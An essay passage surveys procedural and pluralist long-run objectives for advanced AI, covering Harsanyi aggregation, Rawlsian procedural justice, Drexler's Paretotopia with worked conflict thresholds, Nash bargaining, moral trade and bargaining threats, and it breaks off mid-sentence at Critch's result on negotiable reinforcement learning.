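# Procedural and pluralist long-run objectives for advanced AI: fair bargaining, voluntary communities and coexistence

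## What procedural and pluralist objectives for AI are

A long-run objective for AI is what its makers ultimately want very capable AI to bring about or protect, as distinct from the task a user gives it today. Most proposals specify an outcome, such as a happier world or one in which people get what they want. A procedural objective instead specifies how people should reach outcomes (by consent, bargaining or voting) rather than which outcomes are best. A pluralist objective ensures that several incompatible ways of life or value systems can coexist.

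Procedural and pluralist objectives both address what AI should aim at when people disagree deeply about the good, if it becomes able to shape the long-run future. Political theorists have long asked a similar question about the state, and it is now a practical question about AI too. The philosopher William MacAskill observed in *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) that many of the world's biggest companies were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every domain, and that almost no one had described a good world after it.

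Suppose three groups will share the resources that such AI makes available. The settlers want good lives on a few green planets and hardly care who gets the rest. The maximisers want as much as possible of something, such as happy minds, and value the thousandth galaxy as much as the first. The traditionalists need very little matter or energy, but they want a closed community where their children grow up in the faith and outsiders keep away.

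### Three answers

One approach is to pick a good and have AI bring it about. If the AI's developers pick the maximisers' good, the AI will treat the settlers' planets as raw material. Actual proposals are much milder. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want developers to train AI to a fixed minimum of competence, bounded by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for legitimate differences above it. They think pluralism would be dangerous as the main directive because some values produce failing societies. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes human flourishing as the aim but also says the people affected should help set the standards, so the approaches can be combined.

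A second answer is to satisfy human preferences. Its best-known argument is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out in order to criticise the conclusion that others draw from it. Suppose that the AI and all humans obey the standard axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs. Suppose also that the AI prefers x to y whenever every human does. Then the AI must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

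U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not supply the weights, and a great deal hangs on them. Say the settlers' utility climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as they receive the first one per cent of all resources and then stops, while the maximisers' utility simply equals their share. With equal weights the settlers get their one per cent, since it adds a full point on their side and costs the maximisers a hundredth of a point. Give the maximisers more than a hundred times the settlers' weight and the settlers get nothing. Harsanyi argued for equal weights: someone who does not know which person she will be should count each as equally likely. But "equal" presupposes a common scale for different people's utilities, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that any such comparison needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide. (Coherent extrapolated volition, which asks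 what humanity would want on reflection, is a more idealised relative of this answer.)

The third answer is to secure fair processes and coexistence. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that the task is to find a way of choosing principles that suits a world of varied and reasonable beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral theory and install it in machines. On this view, the AI secures the terms on which the three groups deal with one another or stay apart, without deciding which group is right.

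*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that agreement on a procedure leaves other sources of misalignment in place. This is right, because a treaty among the three groups achieves little if the AI that enforces it has aims of its own. All such proposals therefore depend on someone being able to build AI that reliably does what the treaty requires.

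### Procedural and pluralist are different things

Writers often use "procedural" and "pluralist" together, but an objective can be either one without the other. If the three groups held an honest vote on what to do with everything and the maximisers were the majority, the result might be a universe filled with happy minds, with no room for the other ways of life. If an emperor instead assigned each group its own worlds without consulting anyone, and guarded the borders with his fleet, all three ways of life would survive, but no fair procedure would have produced that outcome.

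*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) makes a similar distinction for present systems. Outcome pluralism is variety in what a system produces or lets its users select. Procedural pluralism concerns who has the authority to frame the problem, choose the categories, weigh the evidence and hear appeals. A chatbot that offers a wide range of political opinions has outcome pluralism even if its developer alone decided how wide the range should be.

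Many proposals are both procedural and pluralist. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), for example, defends markets and democracy as institutions for the far future. In the civilisation it imagines, these institutions supply the procedure, and some planets govern themselves with little outside input. The planets belong to a hierarchy of federations in which broader federations impose weaker requirements, and the broadest imposes little more than ground rules for peaceful relations.

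### Rawls on fair procedures

John Rawls drew a distinction in *A Theory of Justice* that helps sort these proposals. He asked whether there is a standard for the right result apart from the procedure, and whether the procedure always meets it. The entry *Procedural justice* (2015) in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon explains his examples. When two people divide a cake by having one cut and the other choose, each gets at least half by her own estimation. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because the procedure always meets the standard. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice because it has a standard, that courts convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no set of rules achieves this every time. A lottery, or any fair gamble, is pure procedural justice because there is no right winner in advance, and whoever wins does so justly as long as the organisers ran the draw fairly.

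Some proposals for AI are of the pure kind, though it can sound as if all of them are. Gabriel (2025) holds in *A Matter of Principle?* that the principles that come out of fair processes are themselves the right target for AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find their approach morally appealing because it avoids any universal account of which consequences are better.

Viatopia is closer to the criminal trial. MacAskill defines it as a halfway stage from which society is heading for one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody can yet describe that future. This definition makes sense only if some futures are better than others regardless of how people arrived at them. Goldstein and Salib likewise argue for the institutions most likely to lead to better outcomes. Paretotopia is the engineer Eric Drexler's name for futures that a wide range of present actors would strongly prefer. Its standard,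 that nearly everyone should end up better off, is rather like the one for the cake, though there may be no procedure that guarantees this result.

So the proposals differ on what would count as failure. If the three groups bargain fairly and the maximisers end up with almost everything, someone who believes in pure procedure would accept the result, while a viatopian might have a serious objection to it.

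A pure procedure also has to be carried out before it can settle anything, just as a lottery has no winner until it is drawn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI could follow norms that people *would* agree on, which saves much negotiation and fills the gaps in incomplete contracts. This seems a reasonable way to fill gaps, but it is an awkward substitute for agreement because the procedure never took place. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted actual discourse with the people affected, whereas one recent proposal has AI model their objections in advance. It adds that simulations by current language models still fall short of the standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions.

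### Gains, losses and guarantees

Several proposals promise that nobody, or almost nobody, will lose. The *baseline* is the situation from which gains and losses are counted. Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses the present as its baseline and describes outcomes where almost everyone is better off than now and almost no one is worse off. A *Pareto improvement* is stricter. It makes at least one party better off than at the baseline and no party worse off, as when the settlers gain a planet that nobody else was using or wanted. A change that leaves even one traditionalist worse off is therefore not a Pareto improvement, though it could still meet Drexler's standard.

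The *fallback*, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point, is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. It can be far from the baseline. Suppose each group holds 10 units today and a treaty would give each of them 200. Every group would have twenty times what it has today, but if the maximisers run the strongest AI and expect to seize 300 without a treaty, they will refuse to sign. How bad the fallback is depends on what the AI systems do to outsiders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that where a system hardly affects anyone else, parties that fail to agree lose only the gains from cooperation, and each can run its own system. Where systems seriously harm others, disagreement can end in mutually destructive conflict or in exploitation.

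A modest offer will satisfy some parties but not others. *Satiable values* can be almost fully met with a small share of total resources, as with the settlers, who would be content with a few planets. With *linear values*, twice the resources are always worth twice as much. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026), MacAskill describes an AI that values resources linearly and so is indifferent between a sure $1 million and an even chance of $2 million or nothing. If it had an even chance of seizing a world economy worth, say, a quadrillion dollars, it would take a sure payment of $500 trillion to match the gamble. He is discussing deals with misaligned AI, but the same arithmetic applies to the maximisers.

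The hard questions for the traditionalists concern borders more than quantities. An *exit right* is a person's enforceable claim to leave a community and live elsewhere. With this right, a young woman who grew up among the traditionalists may join the settlers even if the elders object.

The *guardian* is the AI system, or set of systems, that enforces the procedures and protections but otherwise does not interfere with people's goals. For example, it would stop the maximisers from dismantling an inhabited planet, but it would not tell the traditionalists how to pray. It closely resembles the "existential safety system" that Critch and Krueger (2020) describe in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. That system is made up of people, automated tools or both, and exists mainly to protect global public safety, for instance by warning of conflicts between powerful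 parties or helping to shut down dangerous machines. Critch and Krueger warn that whoever controls such a system could misuse its power. This warning applies even more strongly to a guardian that also polices treaties and exits, because it would have more power.

### Why people want such objectives

One motive for these objectives is moral uncertainty. Gabriel thinks it very unlikely that any current moral theory captures the entire truth, since each leading candidate in the Western traditions either has some strongly counterintuitive implications or leaves too much undetermined. MacAskill argues that every generation felt sure what a perfect society looked like, and that its descendants found its mistakes obvious. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that uncertainty leaves a gap in justification, which democratic approaches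 try to fill by political rather than theoretical means. They doubt that democracy can fill it alone, particularly because AI that answers to a democratic process might still coerce people illegitimately. They lean towards a hybrid of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against an AI monopoly.

Moral uncertainty is a weaker reason for these objectives than it seems, however, because a person can deal with it alone by assigning probabilities to rival moral theories and weighing them accordingly when she acts. Gabriel answers that other people reasonably assign different probabilities, so she would still have to convince them of hers. That seems right, but this answer depends on what she owes to people who disagree with her rather than on her own uncertainty.

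Respect for people who hold other moral views is a separate reason for pluralist objectives, and it would still apply if we discovered the true moral theory. Drawing on what Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism, Gabriel argues that evidence and reason alone would probably not persuade everyone of that theory. Whoever builds AI on a single doctrine therefore imposes it on people who don't accept it, and with a powerful technology that can become domination. He looks instead for an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons.

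The remaining motive is to avoid a fight over who controls AI, and it needs no moral premise beyond a dislike of disaster. Critch and Krueger reason that if several parties cannot easily share control of one powerful system, each feels pressure to build its own first and may neglect safety. A system that takes in the beliefs and values of many users eases that pressure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent planner has the incentive to do so, whereas largely self-interested parties can agree to negotiated norms as long as they see a benefit. This works while the parties need one another, but maximisers who are far enough ahead may respond to the fear of conflict by trying to win quickly.

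These motives also justify the arrangement for different lengths of time. Someone moved by uncertainty could let it lapse once the uncertainty is resolved, while someone moved by respect would keep it for as long as people disagree.

### The main proposals

The table compares five proposals. Moral trade is an exchange that each side accepts because it improves the world according to that side's own moral view. For example, the maximisers might give up a practice that the settlers find cruel if the settlers help with a project that matters more to the maximisers. An archipelago is a world of self-governing communities with different rules, under a common authority that keeps the peace and guarantees that people can leave their community.

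| Proposal | What it guarantees | Who enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paretotopia, in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* | If it succeeds, almost everyone is better off than today | No single enforcer; the parties' own incentives, backed by secure defences | How to divide the gains |
| Bargaining and moral trade | No party accepts less than its fallback | The parties themselves, or an AI that carries out the bargain | Whether the fallbacks were fair to begin with |
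| Archipelago of communities | Peace between communities, and an exit right for each person | A guardian | The rules inside each community |
| Viatopia, from Forethought | A society with the means to steer towards a near-best future, and with its options open | Not yet specified; institutions that nobody can easily overturn | The destination |
| Many AI systems under local norms, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Each system keeps to norms that its stakeholders negotiated for its role | Laws and institutions, perhaps with help from the AI systems | The ends that people pursue within the norms |

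## Drexler's Paretotopia and the argument from abundance

Drexler expects powerful actors to share the gains from AI out of self-interest, so Paretotopia needs no guardian to divide them. He argued this in a talk at an effective altruism conference in London (Drexler 2018) and developed it in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* in 2024. He pictures advanced AI as a range of services that can automate almost any human task, including AI research. Productive capacity could then grow enormously within the period today's decision-makers plan for, and he argues that this prospect changes what is worth fighting over.

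### From a fixed stock to a thousandfold expansion

Suppose two actors, A and B, each hold half of a stock of resources. While the stock is fixed, whatever A gains B loses, so dividing it is a zero-sum game. Drexler assumes that utility follows the logarithm of resources, so every doubling adds the same utility, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. A loss can then hurt B more than the same amount helps A, but their interests still conflict.

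If the stock grows by half, to 1.5, both can gain, since an equal split gives each 0.75. But if A takes 90 per cent, A has 1.35 and B has 0.15, less than a third of what B holds today. So each still has good reason to try to take most of the stock, and to fear that the other will.

With a stock of 1,000, an equal split gives each actor 500. Even if A takes 90 per cent, B gets 100, which is two hundred times the 0.5 B holds today. At that share, B is no worse off than today once the stock reaches 5. For A, going from 0.5 to 500 matters much more than going from 500 to 900. Drexler concludes that a secure share of the expansion matters more than a larger one.

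No one has faced this choice under ordinary growth. At 3.5 per cent a year, which Drexler gives as typical, an economy takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 to grow a thousandfold.

The risk of conflict strengthens the argument. An actor who tries to take nearly everything provokes resistance and may lose what it already has. Drexler claims that, given this risk, trying to take everything has a negative expected gain, so each party does best to aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair.

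### How likely must a grab be to succeed?

Drexler puts no odds on a grab and does not specify what the loser keeps, but it is easy to test his claim with some assumed figures. Suppose that a successful grab yields 90 per cent of the stock Q, and that a failed one leaves the grabber with 0.05, a tenth of its present holding, and no part in the expansion. If p is the chance of success and U is utility, the grab beats an equal split when

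p × U(0.9Q) + (1 − p) × U(0.05) > U(0.5Q)

which means that p must exceed

[U(0.5Q) − U(0.05)] / [U(0.9Q) − U(0.05)]

With logarithmic utility, this threshold is ln(10Q) / ln(18Q), which is about 80 per cent for the fixed stock (Q = 1) and about 94 per cent for the expanded stock (Q = 1,000). With linear utility, it is 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53 per cent, for the fixed stock and 499.95 / 899.95, or about 56 per cent, for the expanded stock.

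The last column of the table shows an actor with satiable values, whose utility rises in proportion to resources up to 10 units and then stays constant.

| Total stock | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility | Satiable at 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 80% | 53% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 54% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 56% | No odds are good enough |

So abundance makes a logarithmic actor much more cautious. It will now go to war only if its chance of failure is no more than about one in seventeen, compared with one in five before. The settlers have no reason to fight, since an equal split already gives them everything they want. The maximisers will still go to war on odds slightly better than even. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses a separate calculation and reaches a figure similar to the one for the logarithmic actor: a great power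 refuses an even split once its chance of dominance passes roughly 92 per cent.

These results depend on how much an actor loses if its grab for power fails. If it kept 5 per cent of the *expanded* stock, or 50 units out of 1,000, the logarithmic threshold would be 80 per cent however large the stock became. Abundance deters a logarithmic actor only if fighting puts that abundance at risk. This is plausible for a war between great powers, but much less so for a quiet commercial or political takeover, where the loser might become a rich minority shareholder.

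### The view from today

Drexler himself points out a difficulty in the argument. Under logarithmic utility, the difference in utility between having 50 and 90 per cent of the stock is always ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.59, however large the stock is. He therefore appeals to how people would see the choice from their present circumstances. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year, he suggests, would care far more about doubling that income than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. He takes this to show the limits of utility functions that ignore a person's current position.

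The intuition is convincing for personal consumption, but governments, churches and founders with large projects may not share it. Even so, the argument does not depend on it entirely. In the same units, the peaceful gain from a 50 per cent expansion is only 0.41, less than the 0.59 at stake in the grab, but the peaceful gain from a thousandfold expansion is 6.9. The gain from the grab stays constant while the amount it puts at risk becomes many times larger, which is why the threshold rises to 94 per cent.

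Drexler's other condition is that the actors face what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay looking back on two years of his writing on AI, repeats this condition in a note. The condition is demanding. Suppose that the thousandfold expansion arrives as ten doublings, and that the actors decide afresh at each one, looking only one doubling ahead. If a failed grab again leaves a tenth of what the grabber held, the logarithmic threshold is ln 20 / ln 36, about 84 per cent, at every doubling. It never rises to 94 per cent, and the actors face the temptation ten times. Far-sighted actors would also consider the later doublings they could lose, but politicians who face an election in two years may not.

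### Satiable wants, rank and power

Abundance can satisfy many ordinary material wants. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger, 5 per cent of it would pay every person then alive $40,000 a year. Drexler adds that more of what people value will be information, which one person can use without depriving another.

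Agreement on such goods may not last once everyone has them. *Convergence and Compromise* treats today's wide agreement on the value of health, wealth and autonomy as weak evidence that people's values will converge later. The settlers and the maximisers both want more wealth now, and their aims diverge only when the settlers have enough.

Positional goods, whose value depends on having more than other people, set a firmer limit. If A and B both want to be the richer of the two, no quantity of resources will satisfy them both. An actor that cares only about its share of the total is like the maximisers in the table, because it values a move from 50 to 90 per cent as much in a rich world as in a poor one.

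Drexler's remedy is to end poverty while leaving everyone's rank unchanged. In his 2018 talk, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the global poor stay at the bottom but have orbital spacecraft. This should reassure people who are already on top, but it offers little to a rising power that wants to overtake its rival, or to anyone who thinks the present ranking is unjust. People can also compete in many different pursuits, such as chess or gardening, so that more of them can be the best at something. This works better for esteem than for territory, because a place like Jerusalem can't be duplicated. Even a person without envy can lose when others grow richer, if they can now outbid her for the one valley she wants.

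Power over other people is harder still, and *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes that the value people place on it "remains problematic". Bostrom and colleagues are more hopeful about typical individuals, suggesting that most would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. That is probably true of most people, but those who end up running armies and AI companies are not a random sample, and their appetite for power is what matters here.

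### Security does much of the work

Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* (May 2025) presents the great powers' choice between cooperation and domination as a table of payoffs. If both seek cooperation, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each faces a gamble that could end at either extreme. He writes that the powers would cooperate if they had mutual confidence and made informed, rational choices.

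Without mutual confidence, the rivals might well not cooperate, because the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Against a cooperative rival, seeking domination yields 100 instead of 95. Against a rival that also seeks domination, it offers a chance of winning, whereas cooperating guarantees −100. Abundance has reduced the temptation to exploit a cooperative rival to five points, but each side still has the same reason to fear being dominated.

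The five points are also questionable. With these payoffs, a power should give up a sure 95 to gamble on victory only if its chance of winning exceeds 97.5 per cent. Drexler admits in a note that figures based on material welfare may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil". If victory were worth 300 to a nationalist government, a 49 per cent chance would be enough to justify the gamble.

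Defence good enough to defeat an attack on a cooperative power would remove the fear. In the 2024 article, Drexler asserts that such defence is possible even between actors with very unequal resources. He calls the question central to Paretotopia but leaves it for further investigation. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* states that abundance addresses motivation, not security, and describes two remedies. AI could design and mass-produce verifiably defensive systems, and "structured transparency" would let rivals inspect specified facts about one another without exposing their other secrets.

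These essays explain what secure defence would require, but do less to show that anyone can build it. Drexler presents it as a truism that advanced AI, if "properly positioned", can thwart anything, giving the example of AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere to stop engineered pandemics. But getting the systems into position is most of the problem, since each power would have to let them into its own laboratories, and he grants that intervention on this scale immediately suggests dystopian prospects. On the forum LessWrong, a reader discussing *How and why to read Drexler on AI* complained that another of his essays, *AI Prospects: Understanding Options in a Hypercapable World*, consists mostly of big metaphors that explain nothing mechanistically. That complaint would be unfair to the argument about resources, which is specific enough to calculate with, but it would have more force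 against the argument about defence.

### Whether the actors believe it in time

The prospect of abundance can restrain only people who expect it. In 2018 Drexler said there was no overlap between the technologies policymakers found credible and those that were realistic given physics and engineering. He planned to begin with milder assumptions, such as very cheap solar power instead of energy on the scale of the solar system, and to work out policies acceptable to the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor alike. Unofficial "track two" talks would produce draft agreements that governments could take up when events discredited business as usual.

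His later essays keep this plan and add that one power, if it sees the case for mutual defence, can push a rival towards it, preferably by warning of the dangers of the race instead of threatening punishment. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic commentary, calls his general approach strategic judo, meaning that he tries to shape the situation so that the powerful will push towards good outcomes for their own reasons. Its open questions include which concrete actions would count as steps towards a Paretotopian world.

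Seven years after the talk, the great powers did not seem persuaded. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicted that the race between the United States and China would intensify as AGI came closer.

Late persuasion may also be badly timed, because the events that convince leaders that an enormous expansion is near could also show them who is ahead, and an actor who is far enough ahead may pass even the 94 per cent threshold. Forethought therefore expects the joint benefit of a deal to shrink as the parties learn more about who would win. Drexler replies that leaders will not have good grounds for confidence in time, because hidden capabilities, algorithmic advances and the outcome of a conflict between AI systems will all remain uncertain. That uncertainty gives a careful leader good reason to hold back, but a leader who is wrongly sure of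 victory will still attack.

### Almost everyone

Drexler does not specify who may be left out of the "almost everyone" in his definition. A future would satisfy this wording even if miners evicted ten thousand traditionalists from an ore-rich valley, as long as eight billion other people prospered. He also sets aside the deep disruption of human affairs he expects great technological capability to bring in any scenario, so his calculation omits some of the losses people would mind most.

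The risk of conflict does not protect the traditionalists either. A and B leave each other's share alone because each can fight back, but they have no such reason to leave alone the share of a group that cannot.

Abundance does let the powerful treat the weak decently while giving up very little. Bostrom and colleagues call this attitude "epsilon-magnanimity". When a tiny fraction of all resources would satisfy a great many modest values, it matters much more that the powerful are generous at all than how generous they are. They limit the idea to values that meet little objection apart from the resources they require. More resources would make it easier to go round the valley, but they will not settle the quarrel if outsiders object to the way the traditionalists bring up their children.

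Bostrom and colleagues also want every person alive at the transition to superintelligence, not just "almost everyone", to receive some share of the benefit, because everyone bears the risk, even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She could receive a share and still be worse off overall if she loses more in other ways. Still, Drexler could adopt the requirement with very little change to his argument. If one unit out of a stock of 1,000 were set aside for people with no bargaining power, it would equal everything that A and B hold today, and A and B would each receive 499.5 units instead of 500.

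## Fair bargaining and moral trade between value systems

Abundance may give the powerful a reason to share, but it does not determine how much each party should get. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash published bargaining theory's standard answer for parties who must either agree on a division or go without one. Writers on AI and the long-run future still refer to it.

### The Nash bargaining solution

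Take two parties with utilities u₁ and u₂, whose fallbacks are worth d₁ and d₂ to them. Among the agreements that leave neither party below its fallback, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises the product of their gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The parties choose a deal that has no Pareto improvement (efficiency). If their positions are interchangeable, they do equally well (symmetry). The units and zero point used to measure each party's utility don't affect which deal they choose (scale invariance). And if the parties would choose a deal from a list, they still choose it after other deals are removed (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

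Suppose the settlers and the maximisers divide a stock of 1, and both get nothing if the talks fail. Their utilities are the same as in the Harsanyi example, where 1 per cent satisfied the settlers completely. If the settlers' share x is below 1 per cent, the product of the two utilities is 100x × (1 − x), which grows as x grows. Above 1 per cent, the product is 1 − x, which shrinks as x grows. The product is therefore largest when the settlers get 1 per cent, which is all they want, and the maximisers get the other 99 per cent.

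Unlike Harsanyi's weighted sum, the Nash solution needs no weights, so it avoids the comparison between different people's utilities that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought no utility theory could justify. If the maximisers' utility is measured in units a thousand times smaller, every product becomes a thousand times larger, and the same deal still has the largest product. The settlers also can't end up gaining nothing, since the product would then be zero. However, the choice of deal now depends on the fallbacks.

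Game theorists have argued a good deal about the last axiom. Suppose two parties who each want as much as possible would split a stock of resources equally, and a new law then forbids the first to hold more than half. The Nash split doesn't change, because the law rules out only deals the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Under that rule the first party's share drops to a third. Both rules seem to be defensible measures of fairness, so designers who build a guardian to carry out "the" fair bargain would already have chosen one over the other.

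### Moral trade

The settlers may also care about what the maximisers do with their 99 per cent, and groups can bargain about that too. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who gives little to charity. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat as long as Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Without either of them changing their moral views, Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, and Paul gets several hundred dollars a year sent to a cause he believes in.

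People on opposite sides of an issue can trade if they agree about something else. For example, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they send both to Oxfam instead. The trade can still be worthwhile if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each values the two campaign donations together as much as $500 for their own cause. They should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam, provided that a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own cause. When the parties must choose a single project, Ord suggests that they toss a coin, or that the side whose project is chosen compensates the other by redirecting some of its donations.

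Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply this idea to the universe in *Convergence and Compromise*. Suppose most people want a future that is good by common-sense standards, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would then have a future close to the best it can imagine. People who want resources soon could also trade with people who can wait, and people willing to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens may already occupy could trade with people who aren't.

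A lack of trust is the main obstacle to moral trade today, and Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust. Factual trust is Victoria's confidence that Paul has stopped eating meat. Receipts, occasional checks or money held in escrow can help, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make contracts close to unbreakable. Counterfactual trust is her confidence that he would not have stopped anyway. This is harder to establish, because Paul himself may not know, and contract law can't help. Worse, if the settlers are known to offer a lot for an end to cruel practices, the maximisers have a reason to start one so that they can be rewarded for stopping.

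### Rival linear values

Instead of the settlers, the other party might be a second group of maximisers, who want to fill the universe with shrines rather than happy minds. If both groups have a fallback of zero, the product of their gains is x × (1 − x), which is largest when each gets half. They then have nothing to trade, because a galaxy is worth the same to both groups wherever it is, so whatever one gains the other loses.

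The exception is a use of resources that serves both values at once. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) points out that two parties who each start with half the resources can only double what they get this way, even if the hybrid society gives each side 99.999 per cent of what it could get from every galaxy. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that was nearly ideal for a hundred value systems at once, which probably doesn't exist. Similar values can make such gains harder to achieve. For example, two groups who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

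How much bargaining can achieve therefore depends on how many people have linear values when they come to bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the number to rise, partly because people who are already very rich have satisfied the wants that money satisfies quickly. Someone who wants a good house and, much less urgently, as many galaxies as possible would be easy to please in a Nash bargain held today. The same person would be much harder to please in one held after everybody has the house. (Critics of pluralism make more of this difficulty.)

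Trade between people with linear values can still work if there are many of them and they share even a weak interest in something. A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a thousandth as much as their own simulations. Acting separately, they all choose the simulations. If they all switch, each person gets a thousandth of the value per galaxy, but from a million galaxies, so each is a thousand times better off. In general, everyone gains from switching when the number of people multiplied by the relative value of the shared good is more than one. With only two people, each would need to value the shared good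 more than half as much as their own project.

But each of the million would do even better if the others switched and they did not. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would fail if one person refused, and if it needed only 90 per cent, each person could hold out in the hope that enough others would sign. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that they would not have to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours wide distribution of power together with a government that can tax, which counts against relying on voluntary agreements alone in a pluralist future. The result also depends on how people decide what to give. Many donors today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes however much good a dollar does, and such people would not give more if cooperation made the shared good cheaper.

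### Threats

Parties usually keep something even if bargaining fails. Suppose that without an agreement, conflict would destroy 0.3 of the stock, leaving the happy-minds group with 0.6 and the shrine-builders with 0.1. An agreement saves that 0.3, and the Nash solution divides it equally, so the happy-minds group gets 0.75 and the shrine-builders get 0.25.

The stronger group can do better by making disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose it commits to desecrating temples on a vast scale if the shrine-builders refuse its terms. This lowers their fallback from 0.1 to −0.3, which is worse for them than owning nothing. The fallbacks now add up to 0.3, so agreement creates a gain of 0.7, which the two sides split equally. The stronger group ends up with 0.95 and the weaker with 0.05.

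| Situation | Fallbacks | Nash split |
|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing without a deal | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| One side is stronger | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| The stronger side also makes a threat | 0.6 and −0.3 | 0.95 and 0.05 |

With two linear parties and a stock of 1, the stronger party's share is ½ + ½(d₁ − d₂), provided this doesn't exceed 1. A party therefore gains from a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the other party more than itself. In the example, the stronger group would profit from its threat even if the desecration cost it half of its own 0.6, since it would still get 0.80. If it could push the shrine-builders down to −0.4 at no cost to itself, it would get the whole stock. All of these outcomes satisfy Nash's axioms, so a fair procedure seems to guarantee very little when one side can choose the other's fallback.

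*Convergence and Compromise* distinguishes threats from trade. After an ordinary trade, neither side thinks the other's offer made the world worse, but the victim of a threat would prefer a world without the threatener, whether or not the victim gives in.

If every threat worked, the victims would lose their resources, but nobody would build the desecrated temples. But some threats may fail and be carried out. For example, a group that has committed to never giving in, in order to deter threats, may face a group that has already committed to carrying out its threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a few executed threats could destroy much of the future's value, because on many moral views bad things count for more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce. Suppose a galaxy devoted to the worst things does 100 times as much harm as a galaxy devoted to the best things does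 good. If executed threats used up 1 per cent of all galaxies, the harm would outweigh all the good in the other 99 per cent. They add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat is carried out.

This is more a reason for worry than a forecast. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the problem deeply and that little public work on it exists, partly because researchers fear that spreading the idea would make threats more common. They still think preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice.

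An obvious remedy is for the guardian to ignore threats when it works out the fallbacks, so that the shrine-builders bargain from 0.1 whatever the other side has vowed to do. But threats can be hard to recognise. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, mentions groups that modify themselves to produce what others regard as bad unless they are paid. A group that has made itself sincerely enjoy desecrating temples can claim that it would be giving up a pleasure by stopping, as Paul gave up meat. The guardian would have to judge how the group came by its values, which is much more intrusive than enforcing a contract.

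### Parties who expect different things

The bargains so far assume that the parties agree about the facts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what two parties should want from a shared AI when they don't. He proves that if the AI's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, each judging by its own beliefs, then the AI must give more and more weight to the party whose predictions come true. At any moment a party's weight is proportional to

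its starting weight × the probability it gave to what the AI has observed so far

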